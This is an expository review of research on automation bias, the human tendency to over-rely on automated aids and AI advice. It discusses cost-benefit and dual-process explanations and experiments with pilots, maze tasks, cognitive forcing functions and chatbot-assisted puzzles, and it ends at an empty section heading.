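# Cognitive mechanisms proposed to explain automation bias

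## What automation bias is and which explanations have been offered

Automation bias is the tendency of people using an automated aid to rely on its output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. They follow the aid when it is wrong, or they miss a problem because the aid did not report it. Psychologists named the tendency in the 1990s, after studies of pilots in automated cockpits, and researchers now also study it in medicine, law and public administration. In many of these settings, the person is there partly to catch the machine's mistakes, and habitually deferring to the machine defeats that purpose. Many experiments have demonstrated the bias, but its causes are less settled. Proposed explanations range from a simple tendency to save effort to the way people's eyes move across an image.

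### The terms, on one example

A radiologist who reads screening mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) might use software that circles any area it classifies as suspicious. The software is a *decision aid*, a system that gives a person an alert, a mark, a diagnosis or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Here, the radiologist decides whether to call the patient back for more tests. The *cue* is the aid's output as she sees it. An image without circles is also a cue, because she can take it to mean that there is nothing to find. The *raw data* are the evidence she would have without the software, which includes the images themselves and the patient's earlier images and file. *Verification* is checking the cue against the raw data before acting on it, which means studying the tissue both inside and outside the circles.

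A radiologist makes a *commission error* when she follows wrong advice, for example by recalling a patient because the software circled harmless tissue. She makes an *omission error* when she passes an image as clear because the software left a tumour unmarked. Radiologists also miss tumours without software, so a missed tumour is evidence of automation bias only if she would have been more likely to find it unaided, which takes a comparison group to show.

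The standard definition of automation bias comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports that they coined the term in 1996 for people's readiness to "use automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually gives a good enough answer for little work. The definition can apply even when the aid is right. A radiologist who accepts every circle the aid draws without examining it has replaced her own search, even if every circle is correct. Dzindolet and colleagues grant that relying on the aid will often be appropriate. They also allow for degrees of automation bias. At the extreme, a person adopts the aid's decision at once. In milder cases, she reasons for herself but gives the aid's decision too much weight.

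By 1998 Mosier and her co-workers were defining automation bias as the omission and commission errors that result from the tendency, rather than as the tendency itself. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) note that this definition explicitly requires evidence against the cue to be available to the person. A pilot who obeys a faulty navigation instruction shows automation bias if his instruments plainly disagree with it, but has merely received bad information if nothing contradicts it. They would also exclude errors by people whose workload left them no reasonable chance to check.

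### The result that needs explaining

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA's Ames Research Center published the comparison in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the same experiment, judging by its design and numbers. Eighty students each sat alone at a simple flight simulator and did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a moving target aligned with the symbol for their own aircraft, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and watched a set of gauges for any that entered a red zone. Half had an aid that announced waypoint and gauge events and told them how to respond, while the other half had only the map and the gauges.

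There were 100 events over eight trials, each a little more than eight minutes long. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and for another six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told the aided students that the aid was not completely reliable and that every other instrument was always accurate, so it was clear which source to believe when they conflicted.

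On the six unannounced events, the aided students missed 2.44 on average and the unaided students 0.18, so the groups caught about 59% and 97% respectively. (The discussion in Skitka's report gives the aided figure as 65%, which does not match the means reported there. The 41% miss rate in Aviation Today's press account of the published paper, *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), does.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or about 65%. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and the share who followed at least one was far higher than 65%. The unaided students received no directives, so the commission figure has no control and only describes how often the aided students followed wrong directives. The comparison between groups therefore supports a claim only about omission errors.

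Other measurements make the result harder to explain. The aid was useful overall, since aided students responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for unaided students. The aided students also underestimated its reliability, putting it at 81 to 82% when it was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in its directives. Both groups rated the task as equally difficult and reported the same effort. The aided students were no better at tracking, though one might have expected them to be if the aid had freed attention for the joystick.

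Professional pilots behaved in much the same way as students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. Aviation Today reports that in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning display falsely showed an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Mosier and others, in which an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using it, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

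People also ignore good advice from automated aids, and an explanation of automation bias has to allow for that. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 slides, each shown for three quarters of a second, and saw an aid's answer before giving their own. They erred 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 13% when it was right, so they relied on it too much more often than too little. In separate studies with the same kind of slides, students saw the aid's answer only after giving their own. At the end they chose whether their own record or the aid's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Even among those who had learned that the aid had done far better, 81% chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to the timing of the advice. But the researchers also used different measures, counting errors on each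 slide when the aid's answer came first and recording a single choice between the student's record and the aid's when it came last.

### Complacency, and newer kinds of aid

A related term, *complacency*, means monitoring an automated process less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. It describes how someone monitors over time, whereas automation bias describes how a cue affects a particular decision. A radiologist who has stopped looking properly at images without circles is complacent even on a day when the software misses nothing. When it does miss a tumour and she passes the image, her complacency has produced an omission error, and both terms apply. If she instead examines the tissue under a circle, finds it normal, and recalls the patient anyway because of the circle, only automation bias applies, because she monitored the aid properly but still let it replace her judgment.

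Researchers long studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on both and proposed a single model based on attention. They found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for the operator's attention, in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias can occur without competing tasks. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found it in people who had only one task, such as reading scans or heart tracings. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of the bias. In the *weak* form, which they regard as close to complacency, a person follows the automated cue without consulting contrary evidence that is readily available. In the *strong* form, the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows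 the cue anyway.

Researchers do not always observe these distinctions. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, treat complacency and automation bias as interchangeable for simplicity. Their review also shows that the term is now used far beyond aviation. It covers 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants, on people who make decisions with the help of AI systems. Jovchevski and colleagues include conversational agents among the decision-support systems they discuss, and *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) applies the 1996 definition to over-reliance on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that fluent and persuasive prose raises the risk of over-reliance.

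Extending the term to chatbot users is natural, but it fits poorly with the condition that the evidence be within reach. The student at the simulator had a gauge next to every directive. Someone who asks a chatbot a question often has no such evidence on the screen and must find the data before they can check the answer. If the condition is applied strictly, some of what people now call automation bias in chatbot users may be ordinary misinformation.

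### Three hypotheses from 1996

Along with their definition, Mosier and Skitka offered three possible reasons for inappropriate reliance on automation. According to the *cognitive miser* hypothesis, people spend no more mental effort than a task seems to need, and the aid gives them an answer without the work of gathering and comparing evidence. According to the *authority* hypothesis, people follow the computer because they see it as the expert, believing it to be more reliable than they are and so trusting it more. According to the *diffusion of responsibility* hypothesis, sharing a task with a machine affects people in the same way as sharing it with a human team. People who share a task tend to feel less responsible for the outcome and to work less hard than they would alone, a drop in effort called *social loafing*.

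Dzindolet and colleagues noticed that these three correspond to the cognitive, social and motivational processes that psychologists already used to explain why human groups achieve less than their members could. They expected all three to work together in a team of one person and one computer. Later writers have tended to favour one explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues sort the literature into a *cognitive-heuristic account*, in which the bias is a by-product of saving mental effort, and an *overtrust account*, in which people trust the system more than its performance warrants. The dispute goes back to Skitka and her co-workers, who named the bias and by 2000 were attributing it to limits on cognitive processing rather than to any belief about the machine's authority.

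### From the cue to the decision

Other researchers have since proposed more specific mechanisms, which are easier to compare if we group them by where the radiologist's process goes wrong. Once the cue appears, she has to open the raw data, attend to them, weigh them against the cue, and decide. How much she cares about the outcome affects how well she does all of this.

Several proposals concern whether she opens the underlying data. If she is saving effort, she skips the earlier images because retrieving them takes time and the circle is already there. If she is thinking intuitively, the circle brings to mind an answer that feels right, so she never starts the slower reasoning that would have sent her to the file. A third proposal is only that people with an aid check less of the underlying data, which leaves the cause open. She might be saving effort, or she might have learned from a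 long run of correct circles that there is little to find.

Even if she does open everything, the circles may draw her gaze, so that she looks at the rest of the image less than she would have without the software. Or she may look directly at the tumour without registering it, an effect called *looking-but-not-seeing*.

The clinician can take in the evidence and still weigh it wrongly. Under *anchoring*, she sees the software's verdict first, and it pulls her own estimate towards it. Under *attribute substitution*, she answers an easier question ("did the software mark this?") instead of the real one ("is this tissue malignant?") without noticing the switch. A belief that machines are superior can lead her to side with the software even when she is fully aware that its reading conflicts with her own. The same belief can also lead her not to look at the evidence at all. When she makes her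 decision, the software's cue may change her *response criterion*, the strength of evidence she requires before reporting a tumour. A circle would lower it, and an image without circles would raise it.

The explanation that people hand over responsibility to software concerns how much the user cares about the outcome. If she feels that a miss is the fault of the software, or of the hospital for buying it, she has less reason to do any of the earlier steps well.

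These explanations are compatible. A radiologist who thinks the software is better than she is has a reason to spend less effort on the raw data, and if she does, she has little evidence to counter the anchoring effect of the software's answer. The same error can also have different causes. Suppose she misses a tumour that the software did not mark. She may never have enlarged that part of the image, or she may have enlarged it but only glanced at it on her way to an area the software had circled. She may have looked straight at the tumour and not registered it. She may have seen a faint shadow and reasoned that the software would have caught anything serious, or felt that the decision was no longer really hers. The patient's file would contain the same wrong entry in every case. Telling the cases apart requires a record of what she opened, where she looked and what she took in. Skitka, Mosier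 and Burdick counted button presses, which could not provide that record.

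## The cost of checking and the wish to save effort

According to the cognitive miser hypothesis, a radiologist with an aid spends no more effort than her task seems to need. Testing that idea requires an account of how she judges what the task needs. One such account treats automation bias as the result of a choice about whether to verify the aid's output. When the aid circles an area on the mammogram, she has a possible answer without any effort, and she has to decide, not necessarily consciously, whether checking it is worth the effort.

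### A rule for when to check

A short formula makes the choice explicit. She checks the aid's output when

q × d × L > c

Here q is her estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, and d is the chance that a check would reveal the error. L is the loss if nobody catches the error, and c is the time and effort the check takes, in the same units as L. Suppose she puts q at 0.05, d at 0.8 and L at 100. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4, and she checks if c is less than 4. If she believes that q is only 0.01, the same check is worth 0.8. If c is 2, she would check in the first case but not in the second, even though the image and the patient are the same.

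The formula is an illustration, not a description of calculations that radiologists actually make. It follows the cost-benefit framework that Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, adopted from behavioural economics, in which people weigh the costs and benefits of different ways of doing a task and choose the one with the most value to them. Someone working with an AI system can do the task alone, verify the system's answer, or accept the answer unchecked, and the formula covers the choice between the last two. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, draw on older theories of monitoring with much the same logic, in which people are more likely to look at information, and to process it deeply, if they expect it to help with their goals.

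Under this rule, skipping a check is not always a mistake. If a check costs 2 and the software actually errs on one image in a hundred, accepting everything costs the radiologist an average of 1 per image, while checking everything costs 2.2 (2 for the check, plus 0.2 for the errors it misses). If the software errs on five in a hundred, accepting everything costs 5 and checking everything costs 3. A radiologist who is right about the error rate may therefore make an occasional commission error and still be following the better policy, although Mosier and Skitka's definition would count her as biased.

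L is also the loss as she feels it. A missed tumour harms the patient far more than it harms her, so how much of the patient's loss she counts depends on how accountable she feels.

### Mazes, explanations and pay

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their framework in five studies with 731 people who do short paid tasks online. Each participant saw mazes with four exits and had to pick the one that the path from the start reached. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that a participant accepted, which is a rate of commission errors. Random guessing would produce an overreliance rate of 25%.

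Some participants saw only the AI's suggestion, while others also saw its proposed route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route ran through a wall, so the second group could check the suggestion by following the line, without solving the maze themselves.

The first study, with 340 participants, varied the size of the maze. In 10-by-10 mazes the drawn route made no difference to overreliance, as the researchers had predicted, because solving a small maze is about as easy as checking a route through it. In 50-by-50 mazes the route reduced overreliance by 1.74, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value, given the model and the data) from 0.89 to 2.76. These figures are in the units of the researchers' statistical model, not percentage points. In 25-by-25 mazes the estimated reduction was 0.92, but the interval ran from −0.31 to 2.08,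 so the study did not clearly show the predicted benefit.

Among people who saw only the suggestion, overreliance was higher in the 25-by-25 mazes than in the smallest ones. The researchers attribute this to the greater cost of checking, but the way they selected the mazes suggests another reason. They kept only small mazes that all six people in a pre-test had solved, and only larger mazes that at least one of the six had got wrong. Participants therefore had good reason to prefer their own answer in a small maze to that of an AI that was right 80% of the time, but less reason to do so in a larger one. They may have accepted more suggestions in the larger mazes because they doubted that their own check would find the right answer, which is a fall in d rather than a rise in c.

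The second study is a better test of whether the effort of checking matters. The researchers recruited 170 more people and gave them the AI's route in words ("left, up, right") beside the maze. Reading directions and tracing them through a maze is much more work than following a drawn line. Overreliance was higher with the written route than with the drawn one, by about 1.6 in both the medium and the large mazes, and the written route did not reduce overreliance compared with no explanation. This also counts against the view that any explanation makes people more trusting, because the written route should then have led to more overreliance than no explanation. One weakness is that the people who saw the drawn route came from the first study, so the researchers did not randomly assign participants to a format.

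In an exploratory third study, the part of the route beyond an illegal crossing turned blue. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions. The blue line made checking easier, but it also marked the suggestion as wrong for anyone who understood it, so q was nearly 1 and there was little left to check.

The fourth study changed L by having each of 114 participants solve some large mazes for a bonus of $0.01 per correct answer and others for $0.50. The higher bonus reduced overreliance by 0.93 (interval 0.41 to 1.46). In the same study, drawing the route on the maze reduced it by 2.47, more than twice the effect of the fiftyfold increase in the bonus. Other amounts might have given a different ratio, but participants clearly responded to both the bonus and the drawn route.

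### Transparent aids and complex checks

An aid can also make checking easier by showing how it reached its advice, which researchers call transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from an aid that was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. For the other half, it also showed the environmental factors the aid had used and their predicted effects on each vehicle. With the fuller display, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload.

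Those results fit the idea that the fuller display lowered c, but earlier experiments with similar tasks fit it less well. In two of them, Tatasciore and her co-workers found that transparency mostly helped people accept right advice, with less improvement in rejecting wrong advice, and made them readier to agree with the aid. Bhaskara and co-workers, whom Tatasciore and colleagues also cite, found that people with a more transparent aid became worse at rejecting wrong advice. Easier checks should above all help people catch errors. Some participants may have taken the extra information as reassurance without working through it.

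The 2024 experiment also varied q. For 67 of the students, the aid labelled each piece of advice "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the label was "somewhat", these students took longer and rejected more of the wrong advice, as expected if a higher chance of error made checking worthwhile. But they also rejected more of the right advice, which successful checking would have prevented, so at least part of the change may have been a greater readiness to disagree. The labels brought no overall benefit.

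Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed existing studies for evidence that the effort of checking influences automation bias. They used the term verification complexity for, roughly, how mentally demanding it is to check the aid's output. When they found automation bias in people doing a single task, the task was typically diagnostic and had high verification complexity. They concluded that the bias is associated with the cognitive load of the decision and not only with multitasking. They also warned that few studies had reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition. Comparing studies cannot easily isolate the effect of complexity, because diagnosing a patient differs from monitoring a gauge in many other ways.

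*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that varied task complexity and interruptions while participants used software that alerts prescribers to errors. Participants overlooked prescribing errors that the software failed to flag, and they acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, neither more complex tasks nor interruptions changed how often they made either mistake. This result fits poorly with a simple account in which people skip checks to save effort, although a more complex prescribing task does not necessarily make any particular alert harder to check.

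### Sparing capacity or spending less

There are two explanations for why people rely on an aid instead of checking it. In the capacity-limit account, which Wickens and Dixon proposed, people have limited attention and rely on the aid because checking it would take attention away from their other tasks. In the other account, people find effort unpleasant and avoid it even when they have plenty of attention to spare.

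If the capacity-limit version is right, the student at the flight simulator follows the aid to protect her other work, and that work should improve. If she is just saving effort, her other work should stay the same and her total effort should fall. In the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, the aid did not improve tracking, which counts against the capacity-limit version, at least for that experiment.

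It does not establish the other version, because both groups reported the same effort, and people who were taking it easy would presumably have reported less. These ratings are crude, and students may have judged their effort against what they felt the task required, so the ratings don't strongly support either version. The tracking result also has limits. The students may already have been tracking about as well as they physically could, in which case extra attention could not have helped. They may have spent the freed attention on listening to the aid and following its directives. With 40 students in each group, a small improvement could also have gone unnoticed.

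Experiments that vary how busy people are give a more direct test, and their results are mixed. The link that Parasuraman and Manzey found between complacency and competing tasks fits the capacity-limit version well. The single-task cases in Lyell and Coiera's review do not, because someone with nothing else to do has no other task to protect. The capacity-limit version could still account for these cases if one demanding diagnosis can exhaust a person's capacity by itself, but then interruptions, which take up some of that capacity, should have increased errors in the prescribing experiment, and they did not. This version may explain complacency in a busy control room well, but it may not be a good explanation of why someone with a single prescription to write accepts a wrong alert.

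### Can any result count against the account?

A sceptic could object that the effort of checking can be used to explain any result. If people follow bad advice, checking must have taken too much effort, and if they catch the error, it must have taken little enough. Unless c is measured separately, the explanation only restates the result.

In the simulator experiment, the students' own estimates of the aid's reliability implied a q of nearly 0.2, and because they knew they could trust the gauges, d was close to 1 for anyone who looked. Checking a directive about a gauge was therefore worth nearly a fifth of whatever a student lost by following a wrong one. Skipping the check made sense only if the effort of glancing at the gauge outweighed that benefit. It might have, since little was at stake in the laboratory, but nobody measured the effort or the loss.

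Vasconcelos and colleagues also suggest that the drawn route did not clearly help in the medium mazes because those mazes were not hard enough. They had expected its effect in the large mazes to depend on how much a participant enjoys effortful thinking, which they measured with a questionnaire. It did not, and they suggest that those mazes were too hard. Both explanations are reasonable, but they came after the results. The wish to save effort can also explain opposite behaviours. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that overloaded users sometimes accept an AI system's recommendations to avoid mental work and sometimes avoid the system altogether, and that researchers do not understand why users differ. A theory of saving effort therefore needs something more to predict which will happen.

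In the fifth maze study, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to put a price on effort directly. They adapted cognitive effort discounting, a procedure that measures how much pay a person will give up for an easier version of a task. Each of 76 participants made five choices between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation as well for a smaller sum, which started at 50 credits. The sum rose or fell according to their choices, moving towards the point at which they valued the two options equally. The credits they were willing to give up measured the value of the explanation.

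Participants gave up about 19 credits more for a drawn route than for a written one (interval 10 to 28), which is a little under two cents at the exchange rate for medium mazes. The drawn route was also the format that had reduced overreliance in the second study. This answers part of the objection, because the value people placed on each format was calculated from their choices about pay, not from their errors. The results for maze size match less closely. Participants gave up about 17 credits more for a drawn route in a medium maze than in a small one, although the first study had found no clear reduction in overreliance in either size.

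The price is also an imperfect measure of effort. Participants earned their bonus by answering correctly, and an explanation that exposes the AI's errors makes a correct answer more likely, so someone who did not mind the work might still give up credits for one. A stricter test would measure how effortful each person finds checking, and whether those who find it most effortful also accept the most wrong advice.

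### Is it mostly a problem of low stakes?

If L matters, researchers may have exaggerated automation bias by studying people with little to lose. In most of the maze studies, participants received $4 for 20 minutes whether their answers were right or wrong, and the effect of the bonus suggests that flat pay of this kind raises overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that studies with and without a bonus may produce different findings, and they caution that their own results may not carry over to high-stakes decisions. Ziadeh and Knoche complain that studies of AI explanations do too little testing with the people who would use the systems, and they find conflicting results on whether domain experts show the bias at all.

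The stronger claim, that the bias appears mostly among crowdworkers, is hard to defend. The first evidence came from students and professional pilots, long before crowdworkers became common in research. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians using a large language model also showed significant automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning. The trial does not show whether higher stakes or easier checks would have reduced the bias.

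Simulated flights only partly address the worry about stakes, because a pilot who shuts down the wrong engine in a simulator risks embarrassment but not his life. To settle the matter, researchers would have to vary the consequences for professionals while keeping the task the same. Even higher stakes may not be enough to make people check, because time is often short where errors matter most. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Such evidence would give them a reason to believe that q was low, though it would not make any single prediction easier to check.

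## Intuitive and deliberate thinking about advice

Under the checking rule, the radiologist weighs, consciously or not, whether to check. But if the tissue looks suspicious as soon as she sees the circle around it, it may not occur to her to check. *Dual-process theory*, a family of theories from the psychology of reasoning, explains how that could happen.

Dual-process theories hold that people think in two ways. System 1 is fast and automatic, and produces an answer with little effort, by association or rule of thumb. System 2 is slow and deliberate. It works through a problem in steps and can correct the first answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, summarise a version by the psychologist Jonathan Evans in which people use System 1 by default and deliberate only when they detect conflict or uncertainty. This version adds a monitoring step between the two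 systems, and the first answer stands if monitoring detects no problem.

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The price that comes to mind for the ball is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. According to the dual-process account, people who answer 10 cents don't check because they feel no doubt. It is hard to believe that they all judged checking to be too much work, since it takes only a few seconds.

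An aid could prevent doubt by supplying the quick answer itself, or by agreeing with a quick answer the person already had and making her surer of it. In this account, people rarely deliberate, partly because deliberation is tiring, but they don't weigh the effort afresh for each piece of advice.

The two accounts therefore predict different things. If people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes, then easier checks and higher stakes should reduce commission errors. If they never think of checking, a simple prompt should reduce errors even when the effort and the stakes stay the same. Time pressure and interruptions should also increase errors, since deliberation needs time and attention. The prescribing experiment, in which interruptions made no difference, is some evidence against that last prediction.

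### The dispute over two systems

Psychologists disagree about whether intuitive and deliberate thinking are two distinct processes. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that key assumptions of the popular two-process models are poorly conceived. Shaw and Nave build on those models but cite other critics, including Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer, who hold that intuitive and deliberate judgments rest on common principles. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, call the distinction reductionist but think it has lasted because researchers can easily use it.

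The monitoring step is especially hard to explain. If the radiologist starts to deliberate because she has noticed that her first answer is wrong, some part of her mind must already have found a better one, which deliberation was supposed to do. One possible explanation is that intuition can produce several answers at once, and doubt arises when two of them are about equally strong. An experienced radiologist might quickly sense that the tissue is normal but also feel inclined to accept the circle, and this conflict would make her look again. A novice who felt only the inclination to accept the circle would not experience the conflict.

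An explanation of automation bias can leave most of this open. It requires only the weaker claim that people sometimes accept advice without thinking to check it, which could be true even if intuition and deliberation are two ends of one scale.

### Making people think before they accept

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that designers build into a task to interrupt quick thinking at the moment of decision. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether such steps reduce overreliance on an AI system. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked that ingredient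 and suggested replacing another one on the plate.

Some participants worked without the AI. Two simple designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. The other three designs were forcing functions, in which participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own decision first and then revise it, or wait 30 seconds while the AI, according to a message, processed the image. Each participant saw two designs, picked at random from a larger set.

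When the AI was wrong, participants with the simple designs picked the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with forcing functions. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the simple designs and 27% with forcing functions. Even with forcing functions, participants did much worse than people without the AI, who found it on 49% of the same questions. For the full answer, which also required the best replacement, forcing functions raised correct answers from 3% to 9%, but the fall in overreliance was small and not statistically significant.

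Across all questions, participants found the right ingredient about as often with the forcing functions (57%) as with the simple designs (56%). Since they did better with the forcing functions when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. Working backwards from the averages gives roughly 67% with the forcing functions and 72% with the simple designs in those cases. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from a general reluctance to accept the AI's suggestions rather than from better detection of its errors.

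The forcing functions also may not have worked by making people deliberate. Participants rated the task as equally difficult with both kinds of design, which is surprising if one kind made them think harder. The three forcing functions also changed how much time or effort it took to check the suggestion or to use it. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway can think about the meal without losing time. Someone who has already given her own answer has done most of the checking, and someone who must click to see the suggestion saves effort by ignoring it. The cost-benefit account would therefore predict an improvement in all three cases. A better test would prompt people to think without changing the time or effort that checking takes.

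Participants found the forcing functions more complex than the simple designs. On average they also liked and trusted them a little less, though those differences could have been due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues found a clearer conflict between what people liked and what helped them. The more participants liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong.

The researchers also measured *need for cognition*, the degree to which a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among those high in need for cognition, and from 3% to 6% among those low in it. Only the first increase was statistically significant, and Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing functions mostly help people who like to think. But a significant increase in only one group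 does not show that the groups differ. Both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

In the same comparison, participants high in need for cognition picked the wrongly suggested ingredient 77% of the time with the simple designs, compared with 50% for those low in it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who enjoy thinking resist bad advice. The second group was hardly more accurate, however, because it made more mistakes that the AI hadn't suggested. People may need some skill at a task, or some care in reading the AI's output, to make the same mistake as the AI.

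Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. It also describes an experiment in which a partial solution from the AI reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but a complete solution reduced it more. If the benefit came from making people do part of the reasoning, the partial solution should have worked better. The complete one was presumably easier to check, as the drawn route was in the maze studies. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add to mental load and worsen performance.

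### A third system

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School think that dual-process theory is incomplete because it assumes that all thinking happens inside the head. They add *System 3*, their name for reasoning that an AI system carries out and a person draws on. One way to use it is *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands part of a problem to the AI but keeps reasoning about the result. Another is *cognitive surrender*, in which she adopts the AI's answer as her own with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave regard surrender as broader than automation bias, which they take to concern particular errors of omission and commission. The two are hard to tell apart under the wider 1996 definition of automation bias, which covers any use of a cue in place of one's own search.

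Their three preregistered experiments used an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought. Participants typed answers to seven puzzles. Those with AI access could consult or ignore a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that appeared beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident rationale. The researchers randomised which answer it gave on each puzzle.

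The puzzles suit the study of automation bias better than most questions people ask chatbots because each one contains everything needed to check the answer, so the evidence against wrong advice is always available. However, *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) notes that overuse of the classic puzzles weakens the claim that they capture people overriding an intuition in the moment. Someone who has seen a puzzle before may simply remember the answer. Adapting the puzzles reduces that risk, though a person who recognises the type may still be on guard.

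In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with access to it answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right, a gain of 25 points, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a loss of 14 (the abstract gives 15). These figures include puzzles on which participants never opened the chat, nearly half of the total. When they did open it, they followed right answers 93% of the time and wrong answers 80%.

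Participants with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77% compared with 65% without it, and their confidence did not fall reliably as they were exposed to more wrong answers. Some of the increase was justified, because they were about five points more accurate than people without the chatbot, averaged over right and wrong advice. But their confidence was almost 12 points higher, and both groups had been too confident to begin with. This fits the idea that advice reduces the doubt that would otherwise prompt deliberation.

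### Deadlines, bonuses and feedback

The second experiment tested the prediction that time pressure stops people from scrutinising advice, so that they follow more wrong answers. All 485 participants had the chatbot, except on one randomly placed baseline puzzle, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The deadline cut accuracy on the baseline puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%. However, participants followed 72% of the chatbot's wrong answers with the deadline and 75% without it, and they did not open the chat more often under the deadline.

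In Shaw and Nave's experiments, a correct chatbot raised accuracy but did not reduce the effect of the deadline. In the combined data from all the experiments, the deadline lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without the chatbot and with one that was right. Shaw and Nave nonetheless emphasise that a correct chatbot protected people from the deadline. Frequent users under time pressure answered 71% of puzzles correctly when the chatbot was right, far above the unaided baseline.

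A separate analysis of the combined data covered only cases in which participants had consulted a chatbot that was wrong. It compared those who followed the advice with those who rejected it and answered correctly. In this comparison, time pressure did increase the proportion who followed the advice. However, the estimate was imprecise, and a deadline could have this effect without changing how carefully people scrutinised the advice, by leaving those who rejected it too little time to solve the puzzle.

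In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, 92% against 88%. They had therefore become better at telling good advice from bad, as one would expect if they had started checking, and not just more reluctant to accept advice in general.

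Shaw and Nave combined the bonus with the feedback, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The bonus raised the loss from a wrong answer, and the feedback gave participants reason to raise their estimate of how often the chatbot erred. Under the checking rule, either change would make checking more worthwhile. The result is good evidence that people can control how much they check, but it does not help decide whether they skip checking because nothing prompts them to check or because they judge that it isn't worth the effort.

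The improvement also looks smaller when compared with how participants did alone. The bonus and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2% on the baseline puzzle, which participants solved without the chatbot, and from 30.7% to 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong. Wrong advice therefore left people about 12 points below their unaided accuracy in the control group and about 19 points below it with the bonus and feedback. These gaps are uncertain because each person had only one baseline puzzle, but they give no sign that the bonus and feedback reduced the harm of wrong advice relative to working alone.

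### Did people stop deliberating?

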